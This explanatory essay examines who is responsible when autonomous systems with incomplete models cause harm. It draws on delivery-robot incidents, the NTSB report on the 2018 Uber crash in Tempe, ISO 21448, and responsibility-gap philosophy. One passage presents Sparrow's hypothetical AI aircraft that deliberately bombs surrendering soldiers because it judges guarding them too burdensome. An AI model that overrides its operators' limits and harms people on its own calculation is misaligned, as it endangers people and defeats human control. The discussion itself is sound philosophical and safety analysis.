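# Responsibility for Harm Chosen by Autonomous Systems Whose Models Are Incomplete

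## What does it take to be responsible for a harm?

An autonomous agent is a system that selects and carries out actions without a human approving each one. Delivery robots, driverless cars and some software are examples. Such a system relies on a model, which is its internal representation of what exists around it, how those things move or change, and what its own actions will cause. Every model is incomplete. When a system hurts someone and its model lacked something that mattered, who is responsible is both a moral and a legal question, and moral philosophy and law can lead to different answers.

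In an invented case, a delivery robot is driving along a pavement when a dog steps into its path. The robot steers around the dog and injures a person sitting on the ground. Its model has categories for people who stand and walk but none for people who sit. A human supervisor, whose job is to watch the robots and step in if something goes wrong, has eight of them on screen in an office elsewhere. The supervisor has three seconds between the robot's turn and the injury to press stop, but does not.

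At least five parties could be responsible: the robot, the developer that built it, the company that deployed it, the supervisor, and the public authority that licensed it to use the pavement. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible actors into AI systems, individual humans, and institutions, including regulators.

Real disputes involve much the same parties. In September 2023, a Starship Technologies delivery robot allegedly reversed into Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, and knocked her down. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that she suffered a spinal fracture. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), her complaint names both Starship and an unidentified remote operator, who she says either failed to intervene or steered the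 robot backwards into her. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, the business that runs a delivery robot is its operator for the purposes of traffic law, and an employee becomes the operator instead only by controlling the robot outside the scope of the job. A customer does not become an operator merely by ordering a delivery.

The developer and deployer can also be different firms. In Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light and a bus braked hard to avoid it. Up to nine people on the bus were injured, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that the robot belonged to the delivery company Bolt and that Starship had developed it. However, Starship's support team had the task of getting the robot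 off the road afterwards.

### What it means for a machine to choose

The robot chose to steer around the dog in the sense that several actions were open to it and it selected one by a rule or a learned policy. A rule might give each possible path a penalty score and select the path with the lowest score. A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions that comes out of training, without a programmer writing down each step. Calling either kind of selection a choice leaves open whether the robot has a mind. Porter and colleagues write "decisions\*" and "actions\*" for the outputs of machines. The asterisk is a reminder that any inquiry into blame or liability has to go back to the people and institutions that build, use or regulate the system.

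The literature usually denies that robots can deserve blame on two grounds. AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot owe legal duties or pay damages. Most philosophers also hold that they are not moral agents, because they lack consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, emphasizes instead that blame and punishment are pointless unless their target can feel them in some way, which present machines cannot. The chapter does not rule out that this might change, but it adds that a capacity for pain would not be enough, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

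Ordinary speech is less careful to separate causing a harm from being to blame for it. The day after the Tallinn crash, Andrei Novikov, a board member of the city's bus company, told ERR News that "the robot is at fault in any case". That may well be right about what caused the collision, but the robot can't be blamed for it.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Porter and colleagues build on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's list of senses of responsibility. Four relations to a harm matter in the case of the robot on the pavement: causing it, deserving blame for it, having to answer for it, and being legally liable for it.

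Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to incur. Porter and colleagues use the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Here the set includes the dog, the missing category, the robot's turn, the supervisor's failure to press stop, and the licence without which the robot would have stayed in its depot. If any one of these had been absent, the others would not have produced the injury. The injured person is also a cause by this test, because they sat down where they did, so the test cannot settle who deserves blame. Porter and colleagues do not use it for that. They treat causation as necessary for blame, and nearly always for liability, but sufficient for neither.

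Blameworthiness is the degree to which a person deserves moral criticism for an act, given what they knew and could do. The Cambridge chapter separates it from causation with the example of a scientist handling a glass tube of poison. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She has caused their deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is a murderer, even though the physical sequence is almost the same.

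A person who owes an answer for a harm must explain what happened and why they acted as they did. Porter and colleagues tie this to authorship. Someone who voluntarily caused a harm they could reasonably have foreseen can rightly be asked why, and a good enough reply clears them of blame. They are to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect. People also owe explanations because of the positions they hold, regardless of what they could have foreseen. After the Tallinn crash, Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that the company was investigating and would share its findings with the public and the police, according to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. El Cronista reports his provisional explanation that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may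 have confused the system, and that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. Aaviksoo gave an answer, but it does not establish whether anyone at Starship did something wrong.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to undergo punishment for it, and it can differ greatly from blame. Novikov said that the Tallinn bus driver was right to brake, but the braking made the passengers fall. A board member of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau told ERR News that, under Estonian motor insurance, the bus's insurer compensates them regardless of fault. The insurer determines who caused the accident only after paying, and it may then recover the money from the robot's owner.

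In the hypothetical pavement case, too, a party can stand in some of the four relations without standing in the others. The licensing authority is a cause of the injury and ought to explain why it let the robot out, but it does not deserve blame if it tested the robot sensibly. The deploying company may have to pay even though none of its staff made a mistake. If an engineer at the developer noticed the missing category and kept quiet to meet a deadline, that engineer is seriously blameworthy. The engineer may still never pay anything, because the common law lets the injured person claim against an employer for an employee's wrongs, and the employer is usually the one with money.

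Having a role in the system's life cycle does not by itself settle whether a person is responsible for a harm, either. A UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics states that responsibility and liability should "always" attach to people according to their role in that life cycle. Porter and colleagues object to the "always", arguing that a machine's behaviour can surprise everyone and cause harm even when every person with a role did their job properly.

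### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions a person must meet before others may blame them. The control condition is that the person could have influenced what happened. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. Most philosophers treat the two as distinct, but some regard knowledge as part of control (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*).

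The supervisor could use the stop button to prevent harm only if there was enough time to notice the danger, understand it and react. This person had three seconds and seven other robots to watch. Porter and colleagues consider it unfeasible to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds, and they regard it as unfair to impose a duty that nobody could carry out. Pressing stop is simpler than taking the wheel of a car, so the ten-second figure does not apply directly, but it does suggest that three seconds is very little time.

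Neither the developer nor the deployer was controlling the robot when it turned. Whether this excuses them depends on when a person needs to have control. The Cambridge chapter argues that earlier control can be enough. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure, but knew of the risk, was able to weigh it, and decided to drive. The chapter concludes that this makes the driver a fair candidate for blame. A company that sends a robot onto a pavement has made a similar decision, but the comparison holds only to the extent that the company also knew what sort of thing could go wrong. If it did not and could not have known, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm that calls for someone to blame although nobody meets the conditions.

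*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge condition with a man, John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought it was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse is weaker if he did not read a conspicuous warning sign above the button, since most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. People sit on pavements in every city, so a developer that never asked whether its robot could recognise them seems to be in much the same position as John when he did not read the sign.

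Philosophers disagree about how exact the foresight has to be. Some of those the entry discusses require a belief that an event of the specific kind that occurred might follow. Others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. Any developer of delivery robots believes that much, so the knowledge condition is easy to meet on the looser view. On the strict view, a developer who never thought about seated people has at least the beginnings of an excuse. It is an odd excuse, because the developer overlooked the same thing that was missing from the robot's model.

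A good record does not settle what a developer should have known. After the Tallinn crash, Aaviksoo said that Starship's robots had passed that junction more than 4,000 times without trouble, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte*. That was a reason to trust the robot there, but a weaker reason to trust it after dark with a billboard shining behind the signals, unless many of those crossings took place in the same conditions.

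### The legal terms

Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take against foreseeable harm. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, part of an open legal casebook, quotes the main factors for judging whether someone took reasonable care from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law: how likely the harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

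Strict liability does not depend on fault: a defendant may have taken every reasonable precaution and still have to pay.

Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defective product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under it, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

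Criminal intent, in the strict sense, means acting with the conscious aim of causing the prohibited result. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, calls this acting "purposely" and treats it as more culpable than acting knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as H2O's *MPC culpability definitions* explain.

Nobody in the robot case intended an injury, so a prosecutor would have to rely on a lesser mental state or on an offence that requires none. A civil claimant has more options, and Perez pleads both strict product liability and negligence, FOX 10 Phoenix reports. The product claim depends on the condition of the robot, whose software and sensors her lawyers call defective. The negligence claim can succeed only if somebody was careless.

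### Three changes to the case

Suppose that the seated person pulls their legs in at the last moment and the robot rolls past. The engineers and the supervisor have all behaved as before, and the model has the same gap. But there is no injury to compensate and probably no investigation. Something close to this happened in Chicago in March 2026, when two companies' delivery robots smashed the glass of bus shelters within days of each other. Nobody was hurt, and one of the companies, Coco Robotics, took "full responsibility for the cost of repair", according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. If a passenger had been on the other side of the glass, the legal case would have been very different, but it is much less obvious that anyone at Coco would have been a worse person.

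Suppose instead that the model did include seated people, and that the robot recognised the person but took the same path because it estimated a two per cent chance of contact and its rule accepted that much risk to avoid the dog. The injury is the same, but the developer can no longer use the excuse that the possibility never came up, since somebody put seated people into the model and somebody set the level of risk the robot would accept. That trade-off now needs defending. The original case involved no such trade-off, because a model without seated people gives no estimate of the danger to them.

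If the supervisor had thirty seconds instead, the control condition would seem easy to meet, and not pressing stop would begin to look careless. But the supervisor has the full thirty seconds only if they are looking at the right screen when the trouble starts, and this supervisor has eight screens. Aaviksoo told ERR News that constant monitoring of Starship's robots is neither physically possible nor economically sustainable, because the company has several thousand of them. The Arizona provision on operators requires a human agent who "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over the robot, but it does not require anyone to actually watch. If the supervisor spent twenty-eight of the thirty seconds looking at another robot, the person who decided that one human could watch eight robots should also have to explain that decision.

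## How does an incomplete model lead a machine to choose a harmful action?

The delivery robot may be unsure about something in its model, or its model may lack that thing entirely. If the robot has a category for seated people but the light is poor, it might estimate a 30 per cent chance that the shape by the wall is a seated person and a 70 per cent chance that it is a bag. This is uncertainty, and the robot can respond by slowing down or looking again. A model is incomplete when it lacks a kind of object, event, effect or cost that matters to the choice. A robot without a category for seated people gives them no probability, not even a low one, and divides the full 100 per cent among the categories it does have.

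### Four kinds of gap

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects real examples of machines with incomplete models. Some models lack a category. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor because it treated the hair as dust. Other models leave out an effect of the machine's own actions. In Boston, driverless cars stopped for gulls standing in the street because their software did not represent that edging forward would scare the birds away. The developers added this later.

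A machine can also choose a harmful action when its predictions are perfectly accurate, if its model has no penalty for the harm. A driverless car could predict exactly how far the water will fly when it goes through a puddle. If nobody included a penalty for soaking pedestrians, driving through fast is still the car's best option because it saves time.

A model can also include a kind of object but leave out one of its behaviors. For example, it might include pedestrians but expect them to cross the road only at crossings.

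In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem by comparing a robot's planning model with the true model of its surroundings, which may contain additional objects, properties and effects. Both models include the same available actions, so the robot can do things whose consequences its own model cannot represent.

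Careful design reduces the gaps in a model but does not eliminate them. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention two old problems in AI research. A designer cannot list every condition that must hold for an action to work (the qualification problem) or everything the action will cause (the ramification problem). Designers also have reason to leave things out on purpose, because the machine has to compute with the model in the time available.

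### Why a missing state counts for nothing

A common rule for choosing under uncertainty is to pick the action with the lowest expected cost. For each action *a*, the machine takes every state *s* in its model, multiplies the probability of that state by what the action would cost in it, and adds up the results:

Expected cost of *a* = Σ P(*s*) × C(*a*, *s*)

The sum covers only the states in the model. A state that is absent contributes nothing, exactly as if its probability were zero.

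In the pavement case, the robot can brake or swerve. It is too close to the dog to stop in time, so braking means hitting the dog. Swerving takes it over whatever is lying by the wall. The developer has set these costs:

| Action | The object is a bag | The object is a seated person |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 20 | 20 |
| Swerve | 2 | 1,000 |

If the robot's model has no category for seated people, it has only the column for the bag. Swerving then has a loss of 2 and braking a loss of 20, so the robot swerves into the person. If the model has the category and gives it a probability of 5 per cent, swerving has an expected loss of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 51.9, and the robot brakes. The two actions have equal expected losses when 2(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p* = 20, which gives *p* = 18/998, or about 1.8 per cent. Any higher probability that the object was a person would have made the robot brake and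 prevented the injury.

If the developer raised the penalty for hitting a person from 1,000 to a million, the expected penalty would still be zero, because the model gives that outcome zero probability. Better cameras would not help either as long as the categories stay the same, because new evidence only shifts probability among the states that the model contains.

The numbers also matter when the model is complete. In the variation where the robot recognised the seated person and accepted a two per cent chance of contact, the numbers above would have made it brake instead, since swerving comes to 21.96. If the developer had assigned 900 to an injury instead of 1,000, swerving would have come to 19.96 and the robot would have swerved.

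Many systems contain no explicit table like this one. A learned policy trained without any examples of seated people might still handle them properly because its training included so many standing people, but it might not. Its developer can find out only by testing it on seated people, which requires thinking of that case first.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the impact. The NTSB investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame or liability. Federal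 law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The system gave each object it detected a label, such as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "pedestrian", and a goal that depended on the label. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was normally to continue along that lane. The system then predicted the object's path from its goal and its tracking history (the positions where the system had already detected it).

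Three features of this design mattered in Tempe. Whenever an object's label changed, the system dropped its tracking history and started again. The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, it could sometimes predict from their speed that they would cross.

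The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles per hour, but it never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
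| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system relabeled the pedestrian, it treated her as stationary again. When a label lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, it predicted that she would follow the lane like a vehicle or cyclist, although she was walking across it. The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so.

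The model's omission of people crossing away from a crosswalk only partly explains the crash. Adding that behaviour would have done little by itself, because the system would have applied it only to pedestrians, and it never classified the woman the car hit as one. If the system had kept her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, it would have had several seconds of sideways movement from which to predict her path. Uber made both changes after the crash, then ran a simulation in which the new software recognised her 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and braked in time. Because Uber ran the test itself, on a case it had already studied closely, the result is better evidence that the diagnosis was right than that the new software was safe in general.

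#### Braking

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a more abrupt change in braking than a set limit. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The car covered roughly 19 metres in that second. The human in the driver's seat could take over during the delay, but the system did not alert her. Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

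After that second, the system would brake as hard as it was allowed to if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and plan a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The rule gave no value to hitting someone at 20 miles per hour instead of 39, so the model left out this difference in harm as well as a behaviour.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one of two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with this braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo had an interest in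 a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, repeated the scenario with a dummy on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

#### The supervisor, the company and the state

The design relied on the supervisor in the driver's seat, but a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding.

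Until the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. The company said that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. It also had cameras pointing at its supervisors but rarely reviewed the footage.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the supervisor was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road and the system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of supervisors and lack of measures against automation complacency (the decline in a supervisor's attention when an automated system usually works). It traced these three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division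 or dedicated safety manager. The other two contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the state's transport department provided insufficient oversight.

Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated cars. If a person was inside the car, the company did not have to submit a statement that it complied with the state's rules. NTSB (2019) later urged the governor to require applications that set out a plan for managing crashes and inattentive supervisors, and to have experts evaluate each application before the state issued a permit.

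These findings list the supervisor first because an attentive supervisor would probably have prevented the death. The order does not rank blame. Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the death too, and a second person in the car might have. Uber had removed both, so by March 2018 one person's attention was almost the only safeguard left against the model's gaps.

### What people intend and what they specify

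*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces such omissions to the instructions that people write. It uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have explicitly specified. The developer of the delivery robot intends it not to hurt anybody on the pavement, but the specification might only tell it to keep half a metre away from people who are standing or walking. The robot can meet that specification in full and still injure someone, in a way that anyone at the company would immediately recognise as wrong.

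Burton and colleagues give three causes of the gap. The first is the system's environment. A city street, for example, is too varied to describe completely, and it keeps changing. The second is the complexity of the system itself, which may go on learning and changing after its release. The third is the transfer of decisions from humans to the system. A human courier already knows that people sometimes sit on the ground, and that running over a stranger's legs is worse than bumping into a dog. When a machine takes over the job, somebody has to build this knowledge into it.

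With machine learning, a system can learn from examples what a pedestrian looks like without anyone writing a definition. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty. The developer no longer has to describe the behaviour in full, but now has to show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended, which is hard without a full description to compare it with. A learned classifier may also give very different results for almost identical video frames. It may give an 83 per cent probability that part of one frame shows a pedestrian, then in the next frame give 26 per cent for a person and 67 per cent for a road sign. The changing labels in Tempe were a problem of this sort.

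### Preparing for what nobody has listed

Uber's system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip that ended in the Tempe crash. ISO 26262, carmakers' long-standing standard for malfunctions, is based on the assumption that a car is safe as long as it works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a vehicle fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. Its first version appeared in 2019, the year after the crash. According to ISO, the standard applies to road vehicles in series production, so it would not bind the maker of a pavement robot, though the maker could use the same method.

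Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out the division at the centre of the standard:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. For the delivery robot, the case of a person sitting on the pavement starts in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 once a tester notices the problem, and to Area 1 once the engineers have dealt with it.

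Finding scenarios in Area 3 is the hard part. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates some of the search. It generates layouts in a simulator, with features such as clutter or narrow passages, and flags those in which the navigation software crosses a safety boundary so that engineers can work on them. The search can find dangerous arrangements that no engineer would have thought of, but only of things that somebody put into the simulator. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that designers build simulators too, and leave gaps in them. For example, if the simulated pavement has no seated people, the search will never find the accident with the delivery robot.

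*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that, besides a list, the standard therefore requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets criteria set in advance, and to keep monitoring the vehicle in use. A criterion might be a maximum number of accidents per kilometre, taken from traffic statistics. Developers can estimate this rate without knowing what the accidents will be, but doing so takes a great deal of driving. Even if conditions had been identical, the 4,000 trouble-free passes through the Tallinn junction would have ruled out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about one in 1,300.

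#### Limits on where the machine works

A developer can also restrict the machine to places and conditions that its model covers well. Burton and colleagues give the examples of motorway systems that work only on certain stretches, in limited weather and without overtaking, and of city vehicles that stay inside a carefully mapped area. Such restrictions make the machine less useful. Uber let its cars drive themselves only on mapped routes, at up to 45 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within all of these limits, which could not control what pedestrians did.

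#### Unfamiliar objects and cautious responses

Another approach is to detect that something is unfamiliar without identifying it. A program can measure how far a new image lies from the images used in training, or check whether different sensors agree. A label that keeps changing is also a warning sign. But a classifier whose category probabilities must add up to 100 per cent can give a wrong label a high probability. It might label a seated person in a dark coat as a bag, with a probability of 97 per cent.

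It helps to reserve some probability for things that are not on the list. If the delivery robot always kept back two per cent for "something else, possibly a person", it would brake, given the figures above. It would also brake for every real bag and hit the dog each time, so the developer has to decide how much unnecessary caution is acceptable. Uber faced the same choice over false alarms. A catch-all category also protects people only if the developer attaches cautious assumptions to it. Uber's system had a category for unknown objects, "other", but assumed that such an object would stay where it was.

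Once a machine has detected a problem, it needs a safe fallback. The draft of the standard that ISO circulated in 2021 describes one in which either a human takes over the driving or the vehicle moves into a "minimal risk condition", which usually means coming to a stop. Stopping is nearly always a good fallback for a slow robot on a pavement, but it is less good if a dog is already under the robot's wheels. A car that stops abruptly in fast traffic creates a new danger.

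#### Learning from complaints

People discover some gaps in a machine's model only after the machine is in use. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the trouble with vacuum cleaners and hair emerged only once the product was on sale in Asia. They describe a method in which people tell the machine about harmful side effects and the machine learns a penalty for them. The assigned task still takes priority, but the machine may perform it less well, within a fixed slack, to avoid those effects. If the quickest route takes ten minutes and the slack is one minute, a delivery robot may take up to eleven minutes to avoid splashing people. A robot that followed this rule strictly would injure someone if avoiding the injury took twelve minutes, and Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

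Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, make the learning more efficient by having the robot choose which situations to ask about and how to ask, such as by requesting approval of an action, a correction or a ranking of two options. In their experiments, the robot learned penalties of 0, 5 or 10 for actions with no, mild or severe side effects, and a classifier extended these penalties to situations that nobody had commented on. They tested the method on four simulated tasks and assumed that human feedback is always immediate and accurate. Until the robot receives its first feedback, it treats all its actions as free of side effects. This is tolerable when the harm is a broken vase, but in the pavement case the first feedback could come only after the robot has injured somebody.

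Xiao and colleagues try to find gaps in a robot's model before feedback reveals them. Their robot uses an AI model to suggest what might be missing, such as a plate in a closed fridge or an unknown effect of pressing a button, and it plans actions that check these guesses while it carries out the task. A delivery robot using this method could in principle guess that the bag is a person and slow down to look. However, the method generates guesses when something missing from the model keeps the robot from reaching its goal. A seated person does not prevent the robot from delivering a parcel, so the method would not generate that guess. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly observe that side effects that stop a machine from finishing its task are relatively easy to find, while those that leave the task unaffected are usually hard to identify at the design stage.

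A machine's model can also leave out how its actions combine with those of other machines. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with robots that do little or no harm individually but cause it together, so testing each one alone would not reveal the combined harm. For AI agents that use software tools, the missing knowledge is often what a tool will change. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied this when evaluating finished agents, for example by replacing the real tools with simulated ones so that risky actions do no damage.

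### Decisions, oversights and surprises

How a gap in a model arose bears on who should answer for it. Several of the omissions in Tempe were deliberate. Uber chose to suppress braking for a second, not to brake when braking could only soften a crash, to switch off Volvo's system and to leave only one person in the car. It had a reason for each choice, and some of the reasons were sound. False alarms are dangerous, and Uber's radars did conflict with Volvo's system. But Uber resolved that conflict after the crash by changing the frequency of its own radars, so it had not been impossible to fix.

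Dropping the tracking history looks more like an oversight. Engineers must have written the rule, but the NTSB recorded no reason for it, and it is hard to believe anyone had worked out what would happen if a pedestrian's label kept changing.

The missing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks is harder to classify. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its supervisors to expect jaywalkers, and supervisors told the investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber therefore knew about the behaviour, but its software did not give pedestrians away from crosswalks the goal of crossing. Uber could have listed this omission, whether somebody decided to postpone the feature or nobody connected the behaviour to the software.

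Developers could list almost any omission in advance if they described it generally enough. The engineers could have predicted that the system would sometimes apply the wrong labels, even though nobody could have predicted the exact sequence it gave to the woman in Tempe. The NTSB criticized Uber for not building in enough protection against such errors. Similarly, a designer in a country where people sleep in beds might not think of hair on the floor, but a colleague from South Korea probably would. The omissions most likely to be impossible to list are things that do not exist when the developer writes the specification. For example, Burton and colleagues expect new forms of city transport to appear and people to change how they behave around driverless vehicles.

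Even these omissions do not stay excusable for long. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 notes that a gap in a specification can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", and one accident can be enough to make it known. Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public collection of side effects reported from real machines, and anyone can add to it. A developer who could not have thought of a hazard alone may be able to look it up there, and one who then leaves it out of the model has chosen to omit it.

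## If nobody could foresee the choice, is anybody to blame?

A developer who knows that a hazard is missing from a machine's model and releases the machine anyway is easy to blame. Blame is much harder to assign when the harm surprised everyone who built, sold or supervised the machine. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody will be to blame for harm caused by machines that learn.

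### The case for a gap

Matthias begins with ordinary objects. Everybody knows roughly what a candle does, so someone who burns down their house while using one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. Learning machines upset this arrangement, for the following reasons:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
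2. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack this control and knowledge over the particular things it does.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. So nobody is to blame for some of the harm that such machines do.

Most of the article defends the second premise. One example is a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, stores how difficult each stretch was, and plans its route from these records. It drives into a hole. No operator steered it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the rover acted on what it had learned since landing. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and injures a small child while running around a flat. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn, so its developer cannot remove them all beforehand.

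*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control it, until blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander is easier to blame, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. He rules out blaming the machine because only something that can suffer can be punished.

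He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. That requirement depends on the ethics of war, and few people would apply it to every death on the roads.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher separates compensation from punishment. If nobody was at fault, the injured person can still be compensated through strict liability or an insurance fund. But on the usual view, people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher cites experiments suggesting that people want to punish wrongdoers in proportion to their guilt. When a robot injures someone, this desire may have no proper target, and he calls the mismatch a retribution gap. He admits that a strict believer in retribution has no grounds for complaint, since no guilty person is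 going free, but he worries partly that people will find a scapegoat.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies with a debunking argument, which casts doubt on an intuition by examining its origin. But people may still want a culprit even if they have no good reason to, so Danaher's worry about scapegoats would remain.

### This act and acts of this kind

The second premise is true of the particular act. The delivery robot's developer could not have predicted that on a certain afternoon it would steer around a certain dog and injure a certain person. But people rarely foresee harm in that much detail. We do not excuse someone who throws bricks off a roof just because they did not know whom they would hit.

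Blame depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, even if nobody could have foreseen the robot's choice. That kind must be narrower than "the robot will injure somebody", because every vehicle manufacturer can foresee that and would then be to blame for every accident. A more useful description is that the robot will drive into people on the ground because it does not recognise them. A developer could have foreseen that by spending ten minutes on a busy street.

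Matthias considers statistical foresight only in a footnote. He says that knowing 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee against errors, so it is no use in deciding who is responsible. But blame does not require certainty. A company that runs a fleet it expects to injure about three people a year has decided to accept those injuries, and others can ask whether it should have. That estimate is less helpful in deciding whether the company should have prevented a particular injury, because it does not show what caused it.

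The argument is stronger for machines that keep learning after release. The gap in the delivery robot's model existed before release, and a test with one seated person could have revealed it. Suppose instead that the robot learned over several months to save time by keeping close to walls, where people often sit. No test before release would have revealed this habit. However, the developer knew that the robot would form some habits, and could have set a minimum distance from walls or inspected what the robot had learned.

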